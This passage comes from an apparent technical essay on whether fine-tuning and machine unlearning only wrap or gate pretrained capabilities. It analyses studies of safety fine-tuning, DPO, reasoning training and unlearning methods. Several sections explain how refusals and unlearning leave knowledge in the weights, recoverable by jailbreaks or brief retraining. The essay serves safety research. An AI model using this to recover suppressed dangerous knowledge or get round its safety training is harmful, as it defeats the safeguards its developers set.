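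Some of these differences arise because certain models already wrote more twists than the control when reverse fine-tuning began. Jain and colleagues write that twist writing fell to close to zero during fine-tuning, but only the two models with randomised instructions started reverse fine-tuning as low as the control. After plain filtering at the small learning rate, the model still wrote a twist in 69% of stories, so fine-tuning had deleted little that reverse fine-tuning could restore. That model gained 19 percentage points in the first 30 steps, the same as the control, though it had less room to improve.

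### Sixteen stories per cell

Jain and colleagues don't say how many stories they generated for each cell of the table, but it was almost certainly sixteen. Of the 28 percentages, 27 are multiples of 1/16 rounded to a whole percent, and the exception, 82%, may be a slip for 81%. Only 17 of the 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 are rounded sixteenths, so this can hardly be a coincidence. The rounding also fits, since Python rounds 12.5 to 12 and 87.5 to 88, and the table has both. With 32 stories per cell, about half the cells should have shown odd multiples of 1/32.

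For a share $p$ estimated from $n$ stories, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which for $n = 16$ is 12.5 points at $p = 50\%$ and about 10 points at 81%. A 95% confidence interval around 50% runs from roughly 28% to 72%. For the difference between two cells near the middle of the range, the standard error is almost 18 points, so a gap has to reach about 35 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

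The results in the table are noisy. After mixed instructions at the medium rate, the model writes twists in 14 of 16 stories (88%) at step 30, 8 (50%) at step 300 and 12 (75%) later. A model that trains only on stories with twists has no obvious reason to start writing fewer of them.

The classifier adds more error. It was right on 92% of held-out stories. If it makes mistakes equally often in both directions, a model that really writes twists in a share $p$ of its stories will have a measured share of about

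$$0.92\,p + 0.08\,(1-p) = 0.08 + 0.84\,p.$$

A model that never writes a twist would then score 8% on average. With sixteen stories, it would get two or more false positives about 37% of the time, so the control's 12% at step 0 is compatible with it writing no twists. The classifier's errors shrink every real difference by about a sixth, so the fine-tuned models' lead over the control looks slightly smaller than it is. The classifier may also be more or less accurate on stories from a small model than on the GPT-written stories in the dataset.

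### What survives the noise

The fairest comparison is between the control and the two models with randomised instructions, because all three start at 12%. At step 30, those two models together wrote twists in 16 of 32 stories, compared with 5 of 16 for the control, a difference that could easily be chance. At step 300, the counts were 24 of 32 and 7 of 16. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would arise about 5% of the time if the models were equally likely to write twists, so this is only weak evidence of a difference.

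Pooling all six fine-tuned models gives a clearer result. At step 30 they wrote twists in 70 of 96 stories (73%), against 31% for the control, and sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. But the pool includes the models that had a head start. It also combines two learning rates, while the single control row has no learning rate listed, so at least some of the models may have trained at a different rate from the control.

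The loss during reverse fine-tuning is better evidence than the table. It averages over the tokens of the stories, so it is much less noisy than sixteen yes-or-no judgements, and it doesn't depend on the classifier. The fine-tuned models' loss on twist stories fell within 30 to 300 steps. The control's loss never got as low, even though the control caught up in how often it wrote twists. So the fine-tuned models had kept something from pretraining that the control didn't learn in 3,000 steps on twist stories.

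On balance, the experiment supports the claim that these protocols leave most of the ability in place. It gives weaker evidence about how much faster the ability returns. None of the three protocols uses a forget term to directly lower the probability of twist stories, as gradient ascent and NPO do. They teach the model other stories, or a different meaning for the instruction, and let the old behaviour fade.

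The control also has an advantage that many controls for unlearning would lack. A model that can write a coherent story about an engine on a railway track already has most of what it needs to add a surprise, so fairly brief training on twist stories is enough. If the unwanted content were a set of dates of birth, general story-writing ability would not help a control, and the gap between the two kinds of model could be much wider.

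Leaving the twist stories out of pretraining still did more than any of the fine-tuning protocols, judging by the loss. Robert Kirk, who proposed and ran the TinyStories experiments, later co-authored *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which applies the same idea to dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* states that safety fine-tuning and other methods applied after pretraining have struggled to make language models resist tampering, and it filters the pretraining data instead.

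## Wrappers in larger language models

In the counting experiments, the researchers knew what the model could do before fine-tuning because they had compiled or trained the ability into it. Nobody has a full list of what a language model pretrained on web text can do. Studies of larger models therefore look for the parts of a network that do a particular job and check whether those parts still do it after fine-tuning.

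There is good evidence that old capabilities survive fine-tuning in larger language models, and that the change fine-tuning makes is often simple. But this change seems much more spread out than in the counting models, where pruning a few neurons could bring the old ability back, and some kinds of fine-tuning add something new.

### Tracking objects in boxes

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how models keep track of things mentioned in a text. Each prompt puts seven objects in seven labelled boxes and asks what one of the boxes contains, so guessing among the objects would be right 14% of the time. The researchers compared the pretrained model Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations with users, and Goat-7B and FLoat-7B on arithmetic problems, Goat-7B with LoRA and FLoat-7B without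 it. The two arithmetic models did much better than Llama-7B on the box task, although they had not been fine-tuned on it.

To find the parts of Llama-7B that do the tracking, Prakash and colleagues ran the model on a prompt and on a scrambled version of it. They then copied the activations along one connection from the scrambled run into the original run and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They repeated this for many connections and dropped the parts that contributed little. This left 72 attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step, and such a set of components is called a circuit. To test how well the circuit worked alone, they replaced the output of every other head with its average in all four models.

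| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, Llama-7B's circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, no LoRA | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. The heads also did the same jobs in every model. Some find the right object's position in the list, others pass this position on, and the rest use it to fetch the object. Prakash and colleagues copied the output of the fetching heads from a model fine-tuned on arithmetic into Llama-7B, which then became as accurate as the fine-tuned model. This could only work if the two models encode the information in compatible ways.

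Prakash and colleagues report that the old circuit accounts for at least 88% of the fine-tuned models' performance. This is true, but it makes the result look slightly stronger than it is, because most of that performance was there before fine-tuning. The arithmetic training added 16 percentage points, and the old circuit alone provides only 7 of them in Goat-7B and 6 in FLoat-7B. When the researchers searched these two models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72.

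So fine-tuning kept the mechanism and enlarged it, which is closer to amplifying a useful capability than to putting a wrapper on one. Nothing in the training discouraged object tracking. Prakash and colleagues also note that they studied only one task and three fine-tuned models.

### Preference training and toxic text

Fine-tuning against a behaviour is a harder test of the thin-wrapper view. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT2-medium, a small 24-layer language model, to write less toxic text using direct preference optimization (DPO), the preference-training method from which NPO derives. The DPO loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred continuation relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the original model's probabilities.

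They began by looking for toxicity inside the pretrained model. A feed-forward step can be written as a sum over its neurons,

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i,$$

where $x$ is the incoming activation and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function. The key vector $k_i$ determines how strongly neuron $i$ responds to $x$, and the value vector $v_i$ is what the neuron then adds to the activation. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments, which it did with 94% accuracy, and picked out the value vectors that pointed most nearly in the probe's direction. Many of these vectors make insults and obscenities more likely. Subtracting just one of them from the last layer's activations reduced the average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text from 0.453 to 0.305.

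DPO reduced the score to 0.208 and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. But the weights had hardly changed. Each parameter had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value, and the toxic value vectors were still there. The activations reaching the toxic neurons had shifted, so those neurons responded less. Lee and colleagues traced this shift to tiny changes in many neurons of the earlier layers. When they enlarged the key vectors of only seven toxic neurons, the score went back up to 0.458.

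The toxic vectors survived, as the wrapper account predicts, but the change isn't structured like a wrapper. The new part alters the input to the old computation so that it is activated less, which is closer to $f \circ h$ than to $g \circ f$. The change also covers many layers, while the wrappers in the counting models were usually in the later ones. Lee and colleagues suspect it is spread out because DPO, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, penalises departures from the original model's behaviour, but they didn't test this.

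Their account of how DPO works also looks incomplete. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) set the toxic neurons of several pretrained models to their activations after DPO and changed nothing else. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the effect comes from elsewhere in the network. The test with seven neurons shows that the toxic vectors still work after DPO, but it doesn't show that DPO worked mainly by avoiding them, because enlarging those key vectors would probably make the original GPT2 more toxic too.

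### Safety fine-tuning

Safety fine-tuning usually teaches a model to refuse some requests and answer the rest. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, a follow-up to the counting paper by some of the same researchers, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied how this changes the weights. They trained small models on an artificial language in which each prompt combines an operation with the text it applies to. Whether a prompt is unsafe depends on the combination, just as "design" is harmless with "a cycle" but not with "a bomb". They then trained the models to give an empty answer to unsafe prompts, using supervised examples, DPO, or a loss that also lowers the probability of the unwanted answer, as some unlearning methods do.

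If $W_{\text{IT}}$ is a feed-forward weight matrix before safety fine-tuning and $\Delta W$ is the change to it, then for an incoming activation $a$ the matrix afterwards computes

$$(W_{\text{IT}} + \Delta W)\,a = W_{\text{IT}}\,a + \Delta W\,a.$$

Jain and colleagues found that the second term was close to zero for safe prompts and much larger for unsafe ones. They also found that the output of $\Delta W$ lies mostly in directions that $W_{\text{IT}}$ cannot produce. For unsafe prompts, $\Delta W$ therefore adds a component to the activations that $W_{\text{IT}}$ could not have produced, and the later layers can respond to it.

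As a result, the two kinds of prompt form separate clusters, especially in the deeper layers. In one measurement, a single direction accounted for about 62% of the variation in activations for unsafe prompts but only 12% for safe ones. Ordinary instruction fine-tuning didn't push the weights into the unused directions as much.

Jain and colleagues also changed the weights directly, replacing $W_{\text{IT}}$ with $W_{\text{IT}} + \alpha\,\Delta W$, and found that $\Delta W$ drives the refusals. As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, the clusters moved apart. Raising $\alpha$ above 1 made supervised examples, the weakest of the three methods, harder to bypass, and did not make the model worse on safe prompts.

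They repeated much of the analysis on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using 500 natural-language instructions, and found similar clusters and weight changes. But they compared the pretrained models with Meta's chat versions, which had also learned to follow instructions, so some of the difference has nothing to do with safety.

This is the closest match to a wrapper in a real language model. The added transformation does almost nothing for most inputs and diverts a particular class of them. These measurements don't directly show that the model can still work out the answers it refuses to give, but the success of jailbreaks suggests it usually can.

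### Simple changes that are spread out

A change that acts along a few directions need not involve only a few neurons, because one direction in activation space can have a component on every neuron. Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, tried to find out how small a part of a network can hold a behaviour learned in fine-tuning. They wrote the weights as

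$$W = W_{\text{base}} + M \odot \Delta W,$$

where $M$ is a mask of zeros and ones that multiplies $\Delta W$ entry by entry. With a mask of all zeros, this is the original model. Their method looks for the mask with the most zeros that still keeps the fine-tuned behaviour within a set loss, and it adjusts $\Delta W$ along the way.

The experiments covered three behaviours in four chat models of up to eight billion weights. The method set 59% to 84% of the mask to zero for refusing harmful requests, 38% to 78% for answering "I don't know" to every instruction, and only 30% to 55% for writing in the style of Shakespeare. Even at that lower range, the masked models lost much of the style. An AI judge scored the style from 0 to 5, giving the fully fine-tuned models between 0.79 and 1.75 and the masked ones between 0.26 and 1.18.

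Saying "I don't know" to everything is a very simple behaviour, but it still needed at least a fifth of the mask, whereas pruning a few weights or neurons could remove the wrapper in the counting models. A better search might find something smaller, but the behaviour was not already confined to a small part of the model. When Lin and colleagues searched for a mask without adjusting the weights, they reached well under half the sparsity they got by adjusting them, so they had to train the model to make the behaviour compact.

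Compacting a behaviour also made it easier to undo. They optimised an artificial input to push a model's activations back towards those of the original, and used it on both the compacted models and ordinary fine-tuned ones. In all six comparisons, the compacted model ended up closer to the original. For refusals in Vicuna-7B, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original was 0.014 for the compacted model and at best 0.293 for the ordinary one. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't automatically make a behaviour thin or easy to switch off, though these comparisons didn't test how quickly further training would undo an ordinary fine-tune.

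### Comparing internal features

Another way to look for what fine-tuning adds is to compare the features a network uses before and after. A crosscoder does this by learning a shared dictionary of features from both models' activations. Each feature has one vector for reconstructing the original model's activations and another for the fine-tuned model's. If its vector for the original model shrinks to zero, fine-tuning appears to have created the feature.

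That inference is often unsafe. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes two ways a crosscoder can make an old feature look new. The penalty that keeps the dictionary sparse can force a feature's vector for the original model to zero when the feature is only weaker there. The crosscoder may also reconstruct the original model's version of the feature from a combination of other dictionary entries.

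A different sparsity rule, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features, may avoid these mistakes. But according to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), the features it keeps tend to be ones the two models share, so the method misses what a narrow fine-tune has added. A crosscoder can therefore overstate or understate how much is new in a fine-tuned model, depending on its sparsity rule, and a count of "new" features is weak evidence either way.

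*Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) similarly finds that medical fine-tuning changes only a small part of a model's representation space and preserves many of the pretrained representations. It compares finished models, so it doesn't show what happened during training.

### Does reasoning training add skills?

Since 2024, developers have trained models to work through problems in long chains of reasoning before they answer. One method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model tries a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Another is distillation, in which the model learns to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model. Both can greatly raise scores in mathematics and programming, so they are a good test of whether fine-tuning only draws on what a model can already do.

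Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving each one many attempts at a problem. Their measure, pass@$k$, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent try, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

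The trained models did better with one try, but the original models caught up and overtook them on every mathematics benchmark with tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about 9 points with 128 tries.

For example, suppose the original model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After training, it solves one 60% of the time and the other never. Its average single-try score rises from 2% to 30%. But with 128 tries per problem, the original model solves about 92% of the problems on average, and the trained one solves half. Training has made the model much more likely to produce one solution it could already find, and stopped it from producing the other. Yue and colleagues saw the single-try score rise during training while the score with 256 tries fell.

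A model given enough attempts may hit the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand on the hardest school-level word problems in a set, those with a success rate below 5%. The original model solved 25 of them, and for 24 of those, at least one of its solutions was properly reasoned. The original models also caught up with the fine-tuned ones in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

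The interpretation of this result depends on the definition of a capability. A model that solves a problem once in fifty tries doesn't meet the earlier definition, which requires the right answer every time, so one could say that training it to be reliable gives it a new capability. Yue and colleagues claim only that the original model could already produce the trained model's solutions. Their evidence supports that for the models they tested, but pass@$k$ measures outputs and doesn't identify the internal mechanisms that produced them.

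Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, studied the mechanisms in nine pairs of models, each an original model and a version of it trained to reason. For each pair, they sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a vector that pushes the original model to do the same thing when added to its activations.

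They then built a hybrid in which the original model writes the solution. The reasoning model runs alongside it, and where the two disagree about the next token, its activations select which vector to add. The measure of success is the share of the gap in accuracy $A$ that the hybrid closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A_{\text{hybrid}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{reasoning}} - A_{\text{original}}}.$$

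The average was about 76% for the four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, although the vectors acted on only about 5% to 12% of tokens. It was about 11% for the four distilled models. The difference remained when Venhoff and colleagues compared models of the same size. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while distillation installs new ones.

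The 76% is fairly convincing, because a handful of vectors can't hold the solutions to mathematics problems. The reasoning model helps the hybrid a lot by deciding when to step in, but that is the part they claim training adds. The 11% is harder to interpret. Distillation might have built new mechanisms, or it might only have changed the model in ways that this construction can't imitate. The smallest distilled models recovered almost nothing and the two largest about 15% to 20%, which would make sense if larger pretrained models already have more of what the teacher demonstrates.

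*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) supports the same conclusion as the reinforcement-learning result. Training one vector at a single layer, with the rest of the network fixed, recovered a substantial part of the gain from full fine-tuning, and this held for many choices of layer. In a model of 1.5 billion weights, such a vector can be as short as 1,536 numbers, so it can hardly contain a new method for solving equations.

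But using an old representation in a new way can itself be a substantial change. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) examines backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. A vector computed from the original model's activations made the reasoning model backtrack, but neither this vector nor one taken from the reasoning model made the original model backtrack. So the original model already had the representation, but only the fine-tuned model used it to trigger backtracking. The wrapper account fits this result if the new response to the representation counts as $g$, although the behaviour is new.

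Reinforcement learning may still be able to add skills. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that more training, better exploration, or longer interaction with an environment might go further. One of their programming models had trained for only 832 steps on 12,000 problems, so the results are weak evidence about much longer runs. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, against Yue and colleagues, that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original abilities when the training problems follow a planned progression, or curriculum. Whether reinforcement learning stays within the pretrained model's abilities may depend on how long training lasts and which problems it uses.

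### What fine-tuning can add

Distillation is the clearest case in which fine-tuning seems to go beyond the pretrained model. Yue and colleagues found that distilled models could solve a wider range of problems than the models they started from, which reinforcement learning did not achieve in their tests. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts, so it can only reinforce solutions it sometimes finds, while distillation shows it solutions it might never have found. Donoway and colleagues similarly distinguish elicitation, which brings out abilities a model already has, from teaching, which gives it new ones.

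New facts are a simpler example. In Mehri and Schütze's relabelling experiment, only fine-tuning could have taught the models that Paris goes with "crab". When a model also labelled unseen cities correctly, it had probably learned a small $g$ from continents to labels, which is a wrapper on an old relation. When it failed on unseen cities, it must have stored at least some of the labels city by city, which is new information in the weights.

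Facts learned in this way tend to be less useful than facts from pretraining. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) treats this as a known problem that needs explaining. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that fine-tuning mainly brings out pretrained abilities and changes style, and that forcing in new knowledge at this stage makes models contradict themselves and invent things more often. So fine-tuning can add facts, but when it succeeds with few examples, the model usually already had most of what it needed.

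The size of the update also matters, since the small counting model lost its old ability when the learning rate was high enough. Studies of real models offer little comparable evidence because they mostly examine models fine-tuned in the usual way. In Lee and colleagues' experiment the weights barely changed, so the survival of the toxic vectors doesn't show whether they would survive a much larger update.

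### When the account holds

Whether fine-tuning adds a wrapper or builds something new seems to depend mainly on what the pretrained model can already do. If a small adjustment to an existing capability solves the new task, gradient descent will probably find that adjustment before it builds a replacement. If the model has no suitable capability, it must learn the skill from the fine-tuning data or fail. It is hard to know in advance whether a large model has a suitable capability, but sampling many attempts at the task or probing for the intermediate results can give a rough idea.

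The fine-tuning data also has to let the model rely on its pretrained abilities. Preferences between two answers, or rewards for the model's own correct solutions, contain little information about how to do the task, so most of the skill has to come from pretraining. Thousands of worked solutions from a stronger model contain much more. The learning rate also has to be low enough, and the training probably short enough, that fine-tuning doesn't overwrite abilities it doesn't use.

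Under these conditions, it is reasonable to expect old capabilities to survive fine-tuning in a large language model, but much less safe to assume that the change sits in a few late neurons that someone could find and remove. A diffuse change can also leave a capability intact, as Lee and colleagues saw, so failing to find a compact wrapper isn't evidence that the capability has gone.

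## The argument from fine-tuning to unlearning

Most of the evidence so far comes from fine-tuning that had nothing to do with unlearning. An argument with three premises carries the wrapper account over:

1. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate on little data tends to add a wrapper when the model already has a relevant capability.
2. Gradient-based unlearning is fine-tuning at a low learning rate on little data.
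3. The knowledge that someone wants a model to unlearn is, by definition, already in the model.

Therefore, unlearning will tend to add a wrapper and leave the knowledge in the weights.

All three premises are roughly true. But the wrapper studies mostly examined skills rather than facts, gradient ascent gives the model nothing new to learn, and RMU changes a part of the network where those studies did not usually find wrappers.

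### How general is the wrapper finding?

The experiments on larger models support a weaker version of the first premise, in which old capabilities usually survive fine-tuning but the change is often diffuse. This weaker version is still enough reason to expect unlearned knowledge to stay in the weights.

It is also unclear what counts as a low learning rate, because a rate that is safe for one capability can damage another, even in very similar networks. Besides the compiled counting model, Jain and colleagues compiled a transformer that finds the fifth-largest letter in a string. Its first block sorts the letters and its last block reads off the right position. They then fine-tuned it to find a letter of a different rank. The counter had survived fine-tuning at a rate of 0.01, but a rate of 0.001 damaged the sorting step. Fine-tuning changed the reading step and left the sorting alone only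 at 0.0001.

Facts may also behave differently from skills. Counting is a procedure the network runs on every string, and destroying it probably means changing many weights that work together. If a single date of birth is stored like an entry in a table, overwriting it could be as easy as hiding it. But a forget set usually contains many facts, and hiding them all with one change may be easier than overwriting them one by one.

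There is little direct evidence on this point, because the tests for skills and facts differ. The counting and story experiments test skills. Deeb and Roger point out that their retraining test requires facts that are independent of each other. A skill such as coding would be hard to split into independent parts, so the test doesn't cover skills.

### Learning rates and step counts

The second premise is partly about the number of training steps. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned their trained counting models for 10,000 steps on batches of 96 strings. Real unlearning runs are much shorter. Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each. They unlearned 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors in ten passes over those authors' data with a batch size of 32, which is roughly 12 to 125 steps.

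RMU runs are a little longer and use higher learning rates. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) uses a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and up to 150 steps with a batch size of 4. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) uses the same learning rate and batch size for 500 steps.

These runs all use Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's usual size. A weight therefore rarely moves much more than the learning rate in one step, so the learning rate times the number of steps is a rough upper limit on how far it can move.

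| Run | Learning rate | Steps | Rate × steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting models, small rate | $10^{-6}$ | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Counting models, medium rate | $10^{-5}$ | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Counting models, large rate | $10^{-4}$ | 10,000 | 1 |
| Gradient ascent and NPO on TOFU | $10^{-5}$ | about 12 to 125 | 0.0001 to 0.0013 |
| RMU, *Unlearners Can Lie* | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | up to 150 | up to 0.0075 |
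| RMU, *Random Perturbations* | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 500 | 0.025 |

By this measure, weights in the TOFU runs can move at most about an eighth as far as in the gentlest counting run. In the longest RMU run, they can move a quarter as far as in the medium counting run. If distance were all that mattered, unlearning should leave capabilities at least as intact as the fine-tuning in the wrapper studies did.

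The comparison is crude, however, because a neuron in the counting model takes 192 inputs, while one in OLMo-7B, a model used in *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), takes 4,096. Small changes to that many weights can add up to a much larger change in the neuron's response. The sorting example also suggests that a safe rate for one network may not be safe for another.

Repeated unlearning is a further complication because changes accumulate in the same weights, even if each request is a small fine-tuning run. Xu and colleagues use learning rates of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $6 \times 10^{-6}$ for a single request. They also simulate 6 to 100 requests in a row, at rates of up to $3 \times 10^{-5}$.

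Unlearning runs also usually include a retain set, which the main counting experiments lacked. Jain and colleagues repeated some of these experiments with pretraining data making up 50%, 10% or 0.1% of the fine-tuning mix, and report that their conclusions held. But their mix included examples of the old skill, whereas a retain set is supposed to leave out the knowledge the model should lose.

### A gate instead of a calculation

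The objectives differ too. A model that learns to count b's has a definite function to learn, which it can compute by adding one to the number of a's. Gradient ascent provides no such function, because its loss falls whenever the true continuation becomes less likely, wherever the lost probability goes. Relevance is defined by whether $g \circ f$ gives the correct output for the new task, but gradient ascent specifies no correct output.

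The natural counterpart of a wrapper is then a gate, which controls how much of the stored answer gets through:

$$g(v) = a\,v, \qquad 0 \le a < 1.$$

Here $v$ is the result of the old computation and $a$ is how far the gate is open. The gate only needs to close when the input is about the unwanted subject and stay open otherwise. The weight changes from safety fine-tuning worked roughly this way.

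The counting experiments don't directly show that gradient ascent will build a wrapper, because their wrappers were calculations. The argument has to assume that closing a gate is easier than erasing the facts behind it, which seems plausible when many facts share a gate and less plausible when they don't.

RMU is a harder case. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) computes RMU's loss at layer 7 and updates only layers 5 to 7, and the two RMU runs in the table use the same layers. In a 32-layer model such as OLMo-7B, these layers are in the first quarter of the network, whereas Jain and colleagues usually found wrappers in the latter half. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) searched for good RMU settings on Llama-3 8B and chose layer 3, which is earlier still. Most of the other settings either left the model unaffected or significantly harmed its general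 abilities.

An edit this early probably spoils the input to the computation that recalls a fact, rather than hiding its result, so it is closer to $f \circ h$ than to $g \circ f$. If so, there may be no layer where the answer is still readable. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of models after Contrastive Unlearn Tuning, which is closely related to RMU, and found that they did only slightly better than chance. They conclude that the method does more than mask the information.

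That doesn't follow, because the layers above the edit keep their pretrained weights. If those weights hold the facts, a small correction in the edited layers could make them usable again. Deeb and Roger point out that probes also fail on RMU models from which jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent relearning in models with public weights. Under the linear-readout definition, such a model has lost the capability, even though its weights may still contain everything needed to restore it.

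### When the training stops pushing

Unlearning might still go deeper than a gate if the training kept working on the knowledge after the output had changed. With NPO, it mostly doesn't, because the weight $W$ on each example's gradient shrinks. If $s = \log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)$ measures how far training has suppressed an example, the weight is

$$W = \frac{2}{1 + e^{\beta s}}.$$

Suppose that gradient ascent increases $s$ by 0.1 at every step, and NPO by $0.1\,W$. Treating the steps as continuous, the number of steps $t$ that NPO needs to reach a given $s$ is

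$$t = \frac{1}{0.2}\left(s + \frac{e^{\beta s} - 1}{\beta}\right).$$

With $\beta = 1$, this gives:

| Probability compared with the start | $W$ | Steps, gradient ascent | Steps, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.18 | 23 | 57 |
| 1/100 | 0.02 | 46 | 518 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.002 | 69 | 5,030 |

Gradient ascent needs 23 more steps to reduce the probability by another factor of ten, while NPO needs about ten times as many steps as it has already taken. In a run of 125 steps, NPO would reduce the probability to between a tenth and a hundredth and then barely reduce it further.

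The weight starts to fade later if $\beta$ is smaller. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is still 0.18 when the probability of the whole answer has fallen by a factor of ten billion. But the probability of a 20-token answer falls that far once each token is about a third as likely as before.

The fade also doesn't protect the model early in training. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) measured the weights on TOFU and found that most were close to 1 during the first pass over the data, regardless of how hard each example was to unlearn. NPO can therefore damage general abilities before it slows down. Adam also partly cancels a fade that affects every example equally, because it rescales gradients by their recent size. Still, as $W$ falls, the retain term makes up more of each update.

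Gradient ascent does the opposite. For a simple linear classifier, Zhang and colleagues show that the gradient for the true class's weights is

$$(1 - p)\,x,$$

where $x$ is the input and $p$ the probability that the model gives to the true class. When the model is 99% sure of the answer, the gradient is a hundredth of $x$. When the model gives the answer a probability of 1%, the gradient is almost all of $x$. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on examples that the model has already stopped getting right.

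Continued unlearning training might eventually damage the stored knowledge, but it also damages everything else, so developers stop early. On the smallest TOFU task, Zhang and colleagues found that at the sixth step gradient ascent came closest to matching a model retrained without the forget set, and then it got much worse. RMU's gradient shrinks as the activations approach their target, because it is proportional to the distance between them.

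Whichever method a developer uses, training tends to have little further effect soon after the outputs or activations look right. None of these losses measures what the weights still store, so they don't directly train the model to remove knowledge that no longer shows.

### Is the knowledge already there?

The third premise sounds true by definition, since nobody needs to unlearn something that a model doesn't know. But a forget set describes a subject, and the model may know only part of it. Before unlearning, the model Zephyr-7B scored 65.5% on the biosecurity questions of the WMDP benchmark and 42.9% on the cybersecurity questions, in the tests by Li and colleagues. Each question has four options. If the model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, the share $k$ of questions that it can answer satisfies

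$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = \text{accuracy}.$$

This gives $k \approx 54\%$ for biosecurity and only 24% for cybersecurity. The original model didn't know the answers to most of the cybersecurity questions, so there was no knowledge for unlearning to hide. If a relearned model did better than the original on those questions, it would have learned something new.

WMDP also mixes facts with skills. Some of its cybersecurity questions ask what input makes a given piece of code return a certain value. Deeb and Roger removed such questions before running their test.

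On TOFU, the model does have the knowledge to be removed, but it comes from fine-tuning on facts about fictional authors, not from pretraining. If fine-tuning makes only shallow changes, these facts may be stored shallowly too. Unlearning could then work partly by undoing the earlier fine-tuning, and success on TOFU would be weak evidence about unlearning knowledge from pretraining.

### A toy model with one gate

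A toy model illustrates what a gate implies for relearning. It stores each fact as a value $v$ of $+2$ or $-2$, where the sign encodes the fact. One shared gate $a$ multiplies each value to give the output $av$. At the start, $a = 1$ and every output is right. Unlearning lowers the gate to 0.1 without changing the values, so the outputs shrink to $\pm 0.2$.

Now someone retrains the model on a few of the facts, changing only the gate, with the squared loss

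$$\tfrac{1}{2}(av - v)^2.$$

Its gradient with respect to $a$ is $(av - v)\,v = -v^2(1 - a) = -4(1-a)$. With a step size of 0.1, each step adds $0.4\,(1-a)$ to the gate, so the gap $1 - a$ shrinks by a factor of 0.6 every time:

$$0.9 \to 0.54 \to 0.32 \to 0.19 \to 0.12 \to 0.07.$$

After five steps the gate is at 0.93 and the outputs are back to $\pm 1.86$. Every fact recovers, including those that weren't in the retraining examples, because they all pass through the same gate. The retraining examples contain no information about the other facts, whose values were never erased.

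Two other kinds of unlearning would give different results. If unlearning had erased the values by setting them to 0 and left the gate open, retraining would have to rebuild each value separately. The retrained facts would return more slowly, with each step multiplying the gap by 0.9. The other facts would stay at 0, since no gate setting turns 0 into $\pm 2$. If instead each fact had its own gate, retraining would open only the gates of the retrained facts.

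| What unlearning did | Output after unlearning | Retrained facts after five steps | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed one shared gate | ±0.2 | ±1.86 | ±1.86 |
| Closed a separate gate for each fact | ±0.2 | ±1.86 | ±0.2 |
| Erased the values | 0 | ±0.82 | 0 |

If facts left out of retraining return, the model must still have had them. If they don't, unlearning may have erased them or hidden each one separately. Deeb and Roger likewise note that their own test could miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model. How quickly the retrained facts return can help, but the difference between 1.86 and 0.82 depends on the numbers chosen here. Smaller values behind the gates would make the gates slower to reopen.

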